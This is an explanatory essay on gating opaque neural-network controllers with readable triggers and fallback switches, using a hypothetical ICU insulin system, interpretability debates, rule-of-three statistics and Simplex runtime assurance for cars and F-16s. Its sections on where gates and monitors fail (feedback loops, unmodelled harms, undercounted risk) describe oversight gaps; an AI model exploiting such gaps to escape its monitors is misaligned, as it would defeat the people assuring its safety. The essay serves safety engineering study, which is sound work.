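# Is it enough to explain when an AI system intervenes without explaining how it acts?

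## What does it mean to explain when an AI intervenes but not how it acts?

Many AI systems that control something have two parts. One part determines when the system acts, when it must stop and when it hands control to something else. Engineers often write this part as a short, readable rule. The other part determines what the system does while it has control. It is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from instructions a person wrote. Someone who inspects such a system can explain exactly why it stepped in at a given moment, but may be able to say very little about why it then did what it did.

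Engineers use this arrangement in medical devices, industrial control, driver assistance and the software around language models. How much assurance it gives is harder to determine. Assurance here means justified confidence, based on proof, testing or analysis, that a system will not cause a stated harm.

### An insulin example

A hypothetical intensive care unit automates part of its insulin dosing. Heart surgery and critical illness raise blood glucose, even in people without diabetes, and staff lower it with insulin. Too much insulin lowers it too far, which is a more immediate danger than high glucose. The unit's software monitors each patient's readings, and once two readings within 24 hours have reached 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a neural network takes over and sets the dose every hour.

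The system is hypothetical, but its parts are realistic. *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) recommends starting or intensifying insulin at that threshold for most critically ill patients, and NEJM Clinician reports the same figure from the association's 2026 guidance. The network is similar to GLUCOSE, a model that Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. They trained it on the records of 5,228 patients to recommend hourly insulin doses for the first day after an operation. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a system close to the full combination, in which a filter detects that a patient has eaten and a learned agent then computes the dose.

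In the hospital example, the *gate* is the software that compares readings with the threshold. More generally, a gate is the part of a system that determines when another part may act, must stop or must hand over control. The *trigger* is the condition that makes the gate change state, which here is two readings of at least 180 mg/dL within 24 hours. The *policy* is the part that selects an action once it has control. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) formally defines a policy as a function from each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In the hospital example, the state is the information the system has about the patient at this hour, and the action is a dose.

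A component is *opaque* when people cannot follow its choices from its inputs and internal workings. The hospital could hold every weight of the network on its own servers and still be unable to follow its choices. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" a little more broadly, for functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, since the company could end it by publishing the function.

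### Reading a rule and approximating one

A component is *interpretable* when people can read its actual decision rule. Under a strict standard that Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person should be able to work through every step from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. A nurse with a chart can do that for the insulin trigger in a few seconds. Lipton also points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so using rules does not by itself make a component interpretable.

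Gates aren't inherently readable either. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), on policies that learn from a supervisor's corrections, notes that when a learned model drives the interventions, it is hard to describe which behaviours trigger them.

A trigger can also be easy to understand and still open to dispute. In the survey *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, half of the respondents reported starting insulin at 180 mg/dL, 32% at 200, about 16% at 160, and three people at 140. A patient whose glucose stays around 190 mg/dL would come under the network's control in some of these units but not in others.

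An explanation made afterwards leaves the policy opaque and adds a second, simpler account of it. That account may be a surrogate, which *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from learned controllers, describes as an interpretable model that mimics the original, or it may be a ranking of the inputs by their influence. Desman's team ranked the inputs to GLUCOSE with a standard technique called SHAP, and found that recent and past glucose readings were key predictors, along with signs of how ill the patient was. This is somewhat reassuring, but the ranking doesn't explain particular doses. In the tenth of cases in the internal test data where GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians disagreed most, mean glucose was 142 mg/dL, and the clinicians gave 5.9 units of insulin on average while the model recommended 1.8. Nobody could derive the figure of 1.8 from the ranking, or use it to work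 out whether the model or the clinicians were right.

Rudin objects to such accounts partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the black box. So any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10%, and users do not know which cases those are. An explanation can also match a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model makes them. In the American data on reoffending that Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could fairly accurately reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race.

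Lipton is more accepting of explanations made afterwards, which may carry useful information even when they don't reveal the mechanism. People explain their own decisions in much the same way. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) proposes a test that narrows the disagreement somewhat. Removing the inputs that the explanation marks as important should make control worse, while removing those it marks as irrelevant should have little effect. The hospital could try this on a simulated patient. A ranking of inputs that passed would deserve more trust, but it would still not be a dosing rule. Staff would have the actual rule for the trigger but, at best, an approximation of how the system chooses the dose.

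### Where the gate sits

The insulin gate gives control to the network. Other gates take control away from an opaque policy or check its actions before they take effect. The assurance differs a good deal among these three arrangements.

An *activating gate* gives control to the opaque policy when its trigger is met. A smoke alarm that calls the fire brigade works this way, since the alarm condition is simple and the crew decides what to do on arrival. The gate limits when the policy can do harm. A patient who never reaches 180 mg/dL never receives a dose from the network, but the gate puts no bound on the dose for a patient who does. Because the trigger picks out abnormal situations, the opaque policy also treats the very patients for whom a mistake may do the most harm.

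A *fallback gate* takes control from the opaque policy and gives it to a simpler *fallback controller*. The hospital might add a rule that if glucose drops below 70 mg/dL, the unit's written insulin protocol replaces the network. Staff would then need to understand less about how the network picks its doses. But because insulin already in the body keeps acting after the switch, they would need to know whether the switch comes early enough and whether the protocol can rescue a patient from the condition the network has left them in.

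An *action check* inspects each action the policy proposes and allows, changes or blocks it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, built one for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Their software predicts glucose levels for each candidate dose and marks the dose as unsafe if the prediction falls below 54 mg/dL. It picks the best of the remaining doses, or switches to a separate safety controller if none remains. Unlike an activating gate, this check covers every dose. But the 54 mg/dL threshold is the only part a person can read. The forecast comes from another neural network, so the check protects the patient to the extent that the forecast is right.

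One system can contain several gates. Huang's design, for example, has an action check with a fallback behind it. Describing a system as "gated" is therefore not very informative unless the description also specifies which way control moves at each gate.

### Starting, acting and stopping

A formal definition from reinforcement learning shows how much of a behaviour its trigger covers. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an *option* as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the behaviour may start, and the policy $\pi$ selects the actions while it runs. After each action, the termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the behaviour stops in the new state; otherwise the policy selects another action. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option is available only where there is a door,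 the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

In these terms, the hospital's rule describes $I$ and the network is $\pi$. The account of the system above omits $\beta$, which determines when the network gives control back. The omission is easy to overlook because a rule for starting seems to imply a rule for stopping.

A rule for when the network starts dosing does not determine when it should stop. Suppose the network stops once the trigger no longer holds. The trigger covers the previous 24 hours, so a patient who had two readings of 200 in the morning still meets it in the evening with a glucose of 90, and the network is still dosing. Suppose instead that the network stops as soon as glucose drops below 180. It then stops just as the patient enters the range of 140 to 180 that the American Diabetes Association committee recommends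 as the goal for most critically ill patients, and it cannot restart until there have been two more high readings. Both stopping rules are short and readable, but they produce very different treatment. Clinicians already treat stopping as a separate decision. The committee recommends a transition protocol for ending intravenous insulin, with a longer-acting injection two hours beforehand so that glucose does not rebound.

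Sutton and colleagues also allow an option to "timeout", ending after a set period even if it has achieved nothing. They suggest that a behaviour should end, too, when an unexpected event takes it outside the situations its policy was built for. A hospital would presumably want both rules, for instance when a glucose sensor fails.

The same gap appears outside medicine. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) presents a learned controller that overrides a tool-using software agent when it predicts that doing so will help. The training data measured the effect of one override followed by the agent's ordinary behaviour, so they did not cover long runs of overrides. The designers added a simple stopping rule. When the controller makes the same proposal three times in a row, it withdraws before carrying out the third, and the unmodified agent finishes the task. In this system the stopping rule is readable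 and the decision to intervene is learned, the reverse of the insulin example.

Designers can also avoid a separate stopping rule by having the gate choose again at every step. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game-playing system where readable rules pick among neural skills. The rule that starts a skill then also determines when it ends. This works well when the condition depends on the present state, but less well when it depends on the past day's readings.

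### Why designers split the system

People usually write the gate as a rule because rules are easy to audit. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on automating mobile-phone networks, turns learned behaviour into a table of IF-THEN rules that operators "can audit line by line". A hospital committee can audit a threshold in the same way. Its members can debate whether it should be 180 or 200, change it in an afternoon, and know exactly what they have changed.

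Designers might avoid writing the dosing as rules too because, as Emunds and colleagues argue, rules for low-level actions multiply until people can no longer read them. In the submarine game Seaquest, an earlier system that chose individual actions by rule needed 16 rules, while theirs, which uses rules only to choose among skills, needed at most four. They claim to explain which skill the system chooses and the goal that training gave that skill, and they state that this leaves out "how it is executed".

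The other reason is performance. Many hospitals use sliding scales, which give every patient with the same glucose reading the same insulin dose. Desman and colleagues call this practice potentially ineffective and dangerous. To test GLUCOSE, they asked two senior endocrinologists to set reference doses for 20 patients. The endocrinologists could see each patient's full record, including what happened next, while GLUCOSE used only the current state. In the internal test data, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the reference by 0.9 units on average, compared with 1.97 units for the clinicians who had treated the patients. In data from other hospitals, the gap was smaller, with average differences of 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. These comparisons used past records, and GLUCOSE did not dose any of the patients.

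Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as neural networks. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes is just as accurate. Hospital glucose records look like the sort of data Rudin has in mind, but predicting reoffending is a single judgement, whereas each insulin dose changes the next reading. Jagtap, writing about the control of fast airflows, expects a real loss of performance in such sequential problems, because a policy with a restricted form cannot represent every strategy that an unrestricted network can.

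Neither argument settles the matter for insulin. GLUCOSE came closer to the specialists than the treating clinicians did, but this doesn't show that it would beat the best readable dosing rule that could be built from the same records. The American Diabetes Association committee already recommends validated written or computerised protocols for intravenous insulin, with predefined adjustments to the rate. These protocols are readable policies for the same job, so a hospital considering the network would do well to ask first how it compares with a readable policy.

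## What does a readable trigger tell us, and what does it leave out?

The argument for splitting a system into a readable gate and an opaque policy is that the policy can cause harm only when it intervenes, and it intervenes only when the trigger condition occurs. Because that condition is written down, people know exactly what it is. They can therefore count how often the policy could do harm, and tighten the rule to make those occasions rarer.

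If all of this holds, the policy can't cause harm more often than it intervenes. A network that takes over insulin dosing once in every 1,000 hours of monitoring can harm a patient at most once in 1,000 hours on average, and the hospital doesn't need to understand the network to rely on that limit. But the limit applies only to how often harm occurs. A dose that leaves a patient shaky for ten minutes and a dose that causes brain damage each count as one harmful intervention, and the same two glucose readings could precede either.

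Reading a rule does not show how often its condition occurs. Every hospital can use the same threshold of 180 mg/dL, but the share of patients who reach it depends on who they are and which operations they have had. The premise that harm requires an intervention is also incomplete, because a policy can harm patients by not acting, as when a patient who needs insulin gets none because a faulty sensor missed the high readings.

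### Why it acted and why it did this

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (Van Fraassen, 1980) offers a precise way to describe what the trigger explains. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question with three parts. The *topic* is the fact that needs explaining. The *contrast-class* is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic itself. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason would count, such as a preceding event or a motive. In one of Van Fraassen's examples, someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else asks why he ate it rather than refusing it, and the answer must describe his motives. Both questions have the same topic, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

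Suppose the network gives a patient 1.8 units of insulin because two readings within 24 hours had reached 180 mg/dL. Those readings fully explain why the gate opened. They don't explain why the network gave 1.8 units rather than 5.9, the average dose clinicians gave in the cases of greatest disagreement with GLUCOSE, because the readings would have been the same if the dose had been 5.9.

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from the alternatives. The trigger shifts a lot of probability from "no dose" to "some dose", but does little to separate one dose from another. Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) reaches a similar result in *Making a Difference*. He requires a cause to have made the difference between what happened and the *foil*, the alternative that did not happen. A rise in temperature explains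 why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than broke the glass. Likewise, the insulin trigger does not explain why the network selected one dose rather than another, because the trigger is present whichever dose the network selects.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between *triggering causes* and *structuring causes*, from the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), helps to locate the missing explanation. A triggering cause is the event that comes before an effect and regularly brings it about. A structuring cause is whatever made the triggering event have that effect. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal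 Models of Mental Representation*, describe a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Someone could describe every step in detail and still not know why the thermostat controls the garage door rather than the furnace. The friend may have wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

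The insulin system has two structuring causes. A committee made high readings trigger the network, and its reasons are presumably in the minutes. Training determined which dose the network gives for each possible state of a patient. The hospital may also have good records of the training, including which patients' data it used and which outcomes it rewarded, but nobody can work out from those records what dose a particular patient will get.

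Even a perfect account of the network's training might not satisfy someone investigating an injury. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism of Dretske's attempt to show that beliefs can explain behaviour even though events in the nervous system trigger it. The criticism is that he explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement rather than another, but not how the state's content contributes to each particular movement. Similarly, the network's training history might explain why it tends to give small doses at moderate glucose levels, but the investigator wants to know about one particular dose, given at three in the afternoon.

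Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, raises a different objection. He imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what this person does by his reasons, although he has no history of learning. Similarly, a copy of the network that came without training records would give the same doses, and an engineer who wanted to know how it computed one of them would have to study how the network works now.

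### How often and how badly

A standard identity from probability theory separates the part of the risk that the trigger controls from the part that it doesn't:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{trigger}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{trigger}] + P(\text{no trigger}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no trigger}]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of an event in a given hour, and $E[\text{harm} \mid \text{trigger}]$ is the average harm in hours when the trigger fires. A readable trigger helps people measure and change $P(\text{trigger})$. The average harm when the trigger fires depends on what the policy does and how ill the patients are.

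Two networks behind the same gate could do different amounts of harm. Suppose doctors score a mild episode of low glucose as 1 and a permanent injury as 1,000. One network causes a mild episode in one of every ten interventions, so its average harm per intervention is 0.1. The other causes a permanent injury in one of every thousand interventions and is otherwise harmless, so its average is 1. The second network causes harm a hundred times less often, but its average harm is ten times higher.

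Unlike the trigger, a fixed maximum dose would directly limit the size of the harm. It is an example of an *authority limit*, a bound on what a component can do once it has control. Some formal designs go further and prove a limit on harm whatever the policy does.

The last term of the formula is easy to neglect. If the committee raises the threshold from 180 to 250 mg/dL, the network intervenes less often, and more patients spend hours with high glucose and no treatment. The term also includes harm from some of the network's own mistakes. Insulin keeps acting after the network hands back control, so an overdose may cause harm when no trigger is active. A hospital that recorded harm only while the network was in control would undercount the harm the network causes.

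### Thirty interventions without harm

Suppose the trigger fires once per 1,000 patient-hours on average. A real cardiac unit would probably see it fire far more often, but this rate keeps the arithmetic simple. The hospital tests the system for 30,000 patient-hours, about two months in a 20-bed unit. The network intervenes 30 times and harms nobody.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons what such a record is worth. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If each intervention independently does harm with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ interventions all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

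$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. With 30 interventions, this gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for more than 30 cases, so this example is at the edge of its range.

The hospital therefore can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the network does harm in nearly one in ten interventions. The risk looks much smaller per hour of use, because a 10% harm rate at one intervention per 1,000 hours means one harmful intervention per 10,000 hours.

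The hospital gets the same hourly figure if it ignores the gate and counts each of the 30,000 hours as a trial. The rule of three then gives 3/30,000, or one per 10,000. So knowing the trigger doesn't tighten the hourly limit at the hospital that ran the test, but it becomes useful when the system moves somewhere else.

Suppose a second hospital treats sicker patients, and the trigger fires there once per 100 hours. The limit of 10% per intervention then allows one harmful intervention per 1,000 hours. If the second hospital relied on the first hospital's hourly figure, it would be wrong by a factor of ten. A readable trigger lets it avoid this mistake before installing the system, by running the rule over last year's glucose records and counting how often it fires.

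To get back to a limit of one harm per 10,000 hours, the second hospital would need to limit the risk of harm to 1% per intervention, which would require 300 interventions without harm. At its own trigger rate that would take another 30,000 hours, or a little less if it counts the 30 interventions from the first hospital. This calculation assumes that an intervention is equally dangerous in both places. The trigger rate can't establish that, and a rate ten times higher is some reason to doubt it.

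The 10% is also a pessimistic limit, but the formula for expected harm uses an average. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper 95% limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend using Bayesian statistics to combine the data with what people already know. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible harm rates before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the average estimate after 30 harmless interventions is about 3%. Another common neutral choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback would prefer a prior based on real knowledge, which here might include how often existing insulin protocols cause low glucose.

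*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several probabilities from the rule of three gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. The hospital's estimate becomes more pessimistic in a similar way if it also uses an upper limit for its trigger rate. Thirty firings in 30,000 hours give a 95% upper limit of about 1.36 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying that by the 10% limit gives 1.36 harmful interventions per 10,000 hours, compared with one from the direct count of hours.

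### Hard cases and feedback

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumptions that interventions are similar and that the hospital's trigger rate is fixed, but either assumption could be wrong.

Designers usually want the system to act in unusual situations, so they set triggers to pick those out. A policy's training may have included few such situations, and good average results can hide this. Suppose developers test the network on every hour in a hospital's past records and find its dose acceptable in 99.9% of them. If the network would have been in control for only one hour in 1,000, its dose could still be unacceptable every time it has control. Because the trigger is readable, testers can pull out the hours that meet it and report results for those alone.

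There may not be many interventions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex. If six of the 30 interventions involved patients with kidney failure, the sample is too small for the rule of three, and the exact upper limit for that group is 39%. A hospital might particularly want reassurance about these patients, because failing kidneys clear insulin slowly and the same dose lasts longer.

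The policy's doses also affect later glucose readings, and hence how often the trigger fires. Suppose the network gives too much insulin. Glucose drops, staff give sugar to correct it, and the next readings rebound above 180. The trigger fires again, partly because of the excess dose. If the hospital estimated the trigger rate from old records, when clinicians chose the doses, the actual rate could be two or three times higher once the network sets them.

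The interventions are then no longer independent either. Thirty interventions could be ten in each of three patients. If the danger lies mostly in how a particular patient responds to insulin, the hospital has closer to three observations than 30, and the exact upper limit for three is 63%.

The trigger rate can also fall when treatment is getting worse, which would look like progress on a dashboard that counted interventions. A network that consistently gave slightly too much insulin might keep patients well under 180 mg/dL, so that the trigger rarely fired again, while more of them developed low glucose.

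### Is good performance enough?

The hospital could accept all this and still not want to understand the network. It could measure harm per intervention in a large enough trial, compare that with the harm from ordinary care, and use whichever is better. People have long disputed whether this is acceptable for high-stakes decisions, and the dispute restarted when neural networks began to perform well on medical tasks.

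The philosopher Alex John London defended the tested-performance view in 2019. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London argued that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation, and that people will die if we reject a more accurate system because it is opaque.

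London's conditions are that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks for which testing has confirmed its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on data from several settings and look for circumstances in which it fails, then compare it with standard care in prospective trials. Hospitals should keep auditing it in use. A readable trigger fits this scheme rather well because it can confine the network to the kind of patients on whom developers tested it, but only if the patients who meet the trigger are like those in the trial.

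Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is a poor guide to solving the problems that led people to ask for it. Usually they want something further, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Interpretability is one possible means to those ends, and treating its absence as the problem makes the other means easier to overlook. The hospital's goal is to avoid injuring patients, so Krishnan's argument implies that it should consider dose limits and trials as much as the inside of the network.

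Rudin disagrees about what understanding a model is good for, arguing that it can improve accuracy. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains because it could interpret the results, find mistakes in the data and correct them. A comparison of finished models on one dataset would miss those gains.

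Rudin also points to information that never reaches the model. COMPAS, the reoffending score, leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and some may not know they need to. A nurse using the insulin network would have a similar problem. If she knows a patient is about to start a tube feed, she can adjust a written dosing rule, but she can't tell whether the network has already allowed for the feed. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A short rule gives people fewer chances to make mistakes and makes those mistakes easier to spot.

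*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. One of its examples is air quality during the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official index with a proprietary model from an outside company. Elsewhere, Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Such errors are evidence against opaque models, but London could fairly reply that they are at least as much evidence of poor testing, since comparing the models' ratings with readings from ordinary monitors should have revealed them.

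Both sides cite a case that is harder to settle. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their risk. The researchers chose a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the asthma pattern. London replied that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. I think this is correct but incomplete, because someone had to notice the pattern before anyone could argue about it, and a readable model makes such patterns much easier to notice.

 

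Later work has mostly narrowed the disagreement. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* accepts the opponents' standard, the quality of the final outcomes, and argues that explanations still matter. An accurate but opaque system can make decisions worse when a person has to work with it, and people who want to improve a system over time need explanations to make the right changes. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it undermines good decisions by clinicians working with machines or results that generalise. The second hospital had trouble with generalising, because it could count its own triggers but could not tell whether the network would dose its patients as safely.

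Savulescu, Babic and Cohen are sceptical of explanations made afterwards, but also doubt that Rudin's alternative is always available. They distinguish the reason that moved an agent to act from a reason that would justify the action. Explanation software is meant to identify the first kind of reason, but at most it gives the second. A falling glucose level might justify a dose of 1.8 units even if something else produced that dose. Simple models would avoid this problem, but they are difficult to build for images and text. The insulin network works from structured records, so that difficulty is little reason to avoid a simple model there.

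It also matters who acts on the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical tool that lacks explainability. The case against autonomous black boxes applies to the insulin network, because it sets doses itself once the gate opens.

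Much also depends on the amount of testing. Patients had taken aspirin for nearly a century, while the network has made only 30 interventions. To bring the upper limit down to one harmful intervention in 1,000, the first hospital would need about 3,000 interventions without harm. At one intervention per 1,000 hours, that would take three million hours, or roughly 17 years in a unit with 20 beds. Pooling results from many hospitals would take less time, if their patients are similar enough to count together. Reading a dosing rule would let specialists find some dangerous doses before any patient received them. They would still need the trial, because a clear rule can be wrong about how patients respond.

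## When can a simple trigger guarantee safety around an opaque controller?

A hospital that relies only on trials may need thousands of harmless interventions before it can put a tight upper bound on the risk from an opaque policy. Engineers who control vehicles, aircraft and power equipment can sometimes prove instead that a stated harm won't happen, whatever the policy does. To do this, they need a description of how the machine moves and a simple fallback controller that reliably keeps it out of danger. The proof depends on the gate, the fallback controller and the physics, so nobody has to understand the neural network.

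### How the Simplex architecture works

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. It has three parts. The advanced controller, which can be an opaque policy, does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The baseline controller, which is the fallback controller, is less capable, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time. The decision module, which is the fallback gate, monitors the system and switches control to the baseline controller.

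Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student can drive badly as long as the instructor can still take over and prevent a crash.

The gate can't wait until the system is in danger, because a moving machine takes time to stop or turn. It has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this precisely. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $k(s)$ be the fallback's action in state $s$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* $R$ is the largest set of states for which

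$$R \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, k(s)) \in R$$

The region $R$ contains no unsafe state, and the fallback always keeps the system inside it. The gate gives control to the fallback whenever the policy's next action could take the system out of $R$.

Safety then follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in $R$. If the policy has control at the next step, the gate has already verified that its action leads to another state in $R$. If the fallback has control, the definition of $R$ keeps the system there. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system is in $R$ at every step. Harm could also occur between two checks, so Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, require the gate to switch if the action could reach an unsafe state before the next check.

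The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions. It would still hold if the policy chose them at random, or if an attacker controlled the policy but not the gate.

### A braking example

Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². A car at speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2b$, which here is 40 metres.

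Braking at 40 metres would be slightly too late. The gate checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the network could do anything the car allows between checks. The worst it can do is accelerate as hard as the engine permits, at 2 m/s². In 0.1 seconds the car would travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs 40.8 metres to stop. With $T$ for the time between checks and $a$ for the greatest acceleration, the total is

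$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} = 2.01 + 40.80 \approx 42.8 \text{ metres}$$

The gate must therefore start braking when the gap falls below about 42.8 metres. Above that, the car can still stop even if the network accelerates at full power until the next check. The formula depends on the speed, the time between checks, the engine and the brakes, but not on the network's policy, so engineers could replace the network and keep the same rule.

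The time between checks matters more than the engine's power. If the gate checked only once a second, it would have to brake at 69.4 metres, whereas doubling the maximum acceleration adds only 0.8 metres when there are ten checks a second. The gate can also brake slightly later if it checks the network's proposed action first. If the network proposes holding the current speed for 0.1 seconds, the required gap is only 42 metres. Phan and colleagues note that such a rule can be built by simulating the next step or by computing every state the system could reach in that step.

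The US Air Force uses similar logic with human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares an F-16's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to climb clear, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn or misjudged the height, and the system responds the same way in either case. The Air Force began using it in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing the crash, so it acts very late. These saves are good evidence that the approach works outside a laboratory, but they are not a proof. The system also covers only collisions with mapped ground, not with other aircraft.

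### Choosing the harm and the trigger

The braking rule uses speed as well as distance because distance alone doesn't show whether the car can stop. Insulin dosing has a similar problem because no controller can take insulin back out of the body. Phan and colleagues built a Simplex system for a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that automatically gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The system's fallback can only turn off the pump, so a state is recoverable if glucose would stay at or above 4 millimoles per litre (about 72 mg/dL) with the pump off.

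A fixed glucose threshold, such as 70 mg/dL, can't guarantee that an insulin pump is safe. It may already be too late for turning off the pump to help a patient at 110 with a large dose still acting, while a patient at 80 with little insulin in the body may be in no danger. A gate that reads only current glucose can't distinguish these patients. To guarantee safety, it needs a model of how each patient will respond to the insulin already given, and that model is much less certain than the equation for a braking car.

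The guarantee also covers only the harm that engineers wrote into $U$. Phan and colleagues give 4 to 11 millimoles per litre as the safe glucose range, but their recoverability test uses only the lower limit. Turning off the pump protects against low glucose but lets high glucose get worse in someone who makes no insulin. A hospital told that the system is "provably safe" would need to ask which harm the proof rules out.

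### Does the fallback need a proof?

A fallback that only has to brake a car on an empty road is easy to analyse. But for a group of fast aircraft, which cannot stop, proving in advance that a fallback is safe may be as hard as proving that the advanced controller is. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation.

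Their gate always stores a complete escape plan, a sequence of commands it has already found to be safe indefinitely. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the unverified fallback proposes a plan that begins with that action. The gate predicts where the plan would lead. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the policy's action goes ahead. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan. The induction now applies to plans. The first plan is safe, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the system always has a safe plan to follow even when both controllers are wrong.

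The design was tested on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the gate set to require 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, while the gate kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

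A half-foot margin is enough in a simulation where the gate can predict each flight with the same equations that move the aircraft, but it would not be enough in gusty air. Mehmood and colleagues included uncertainty in a separate test with seven simulated robots, where the gate computed all the positions the robots might reach. This computation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

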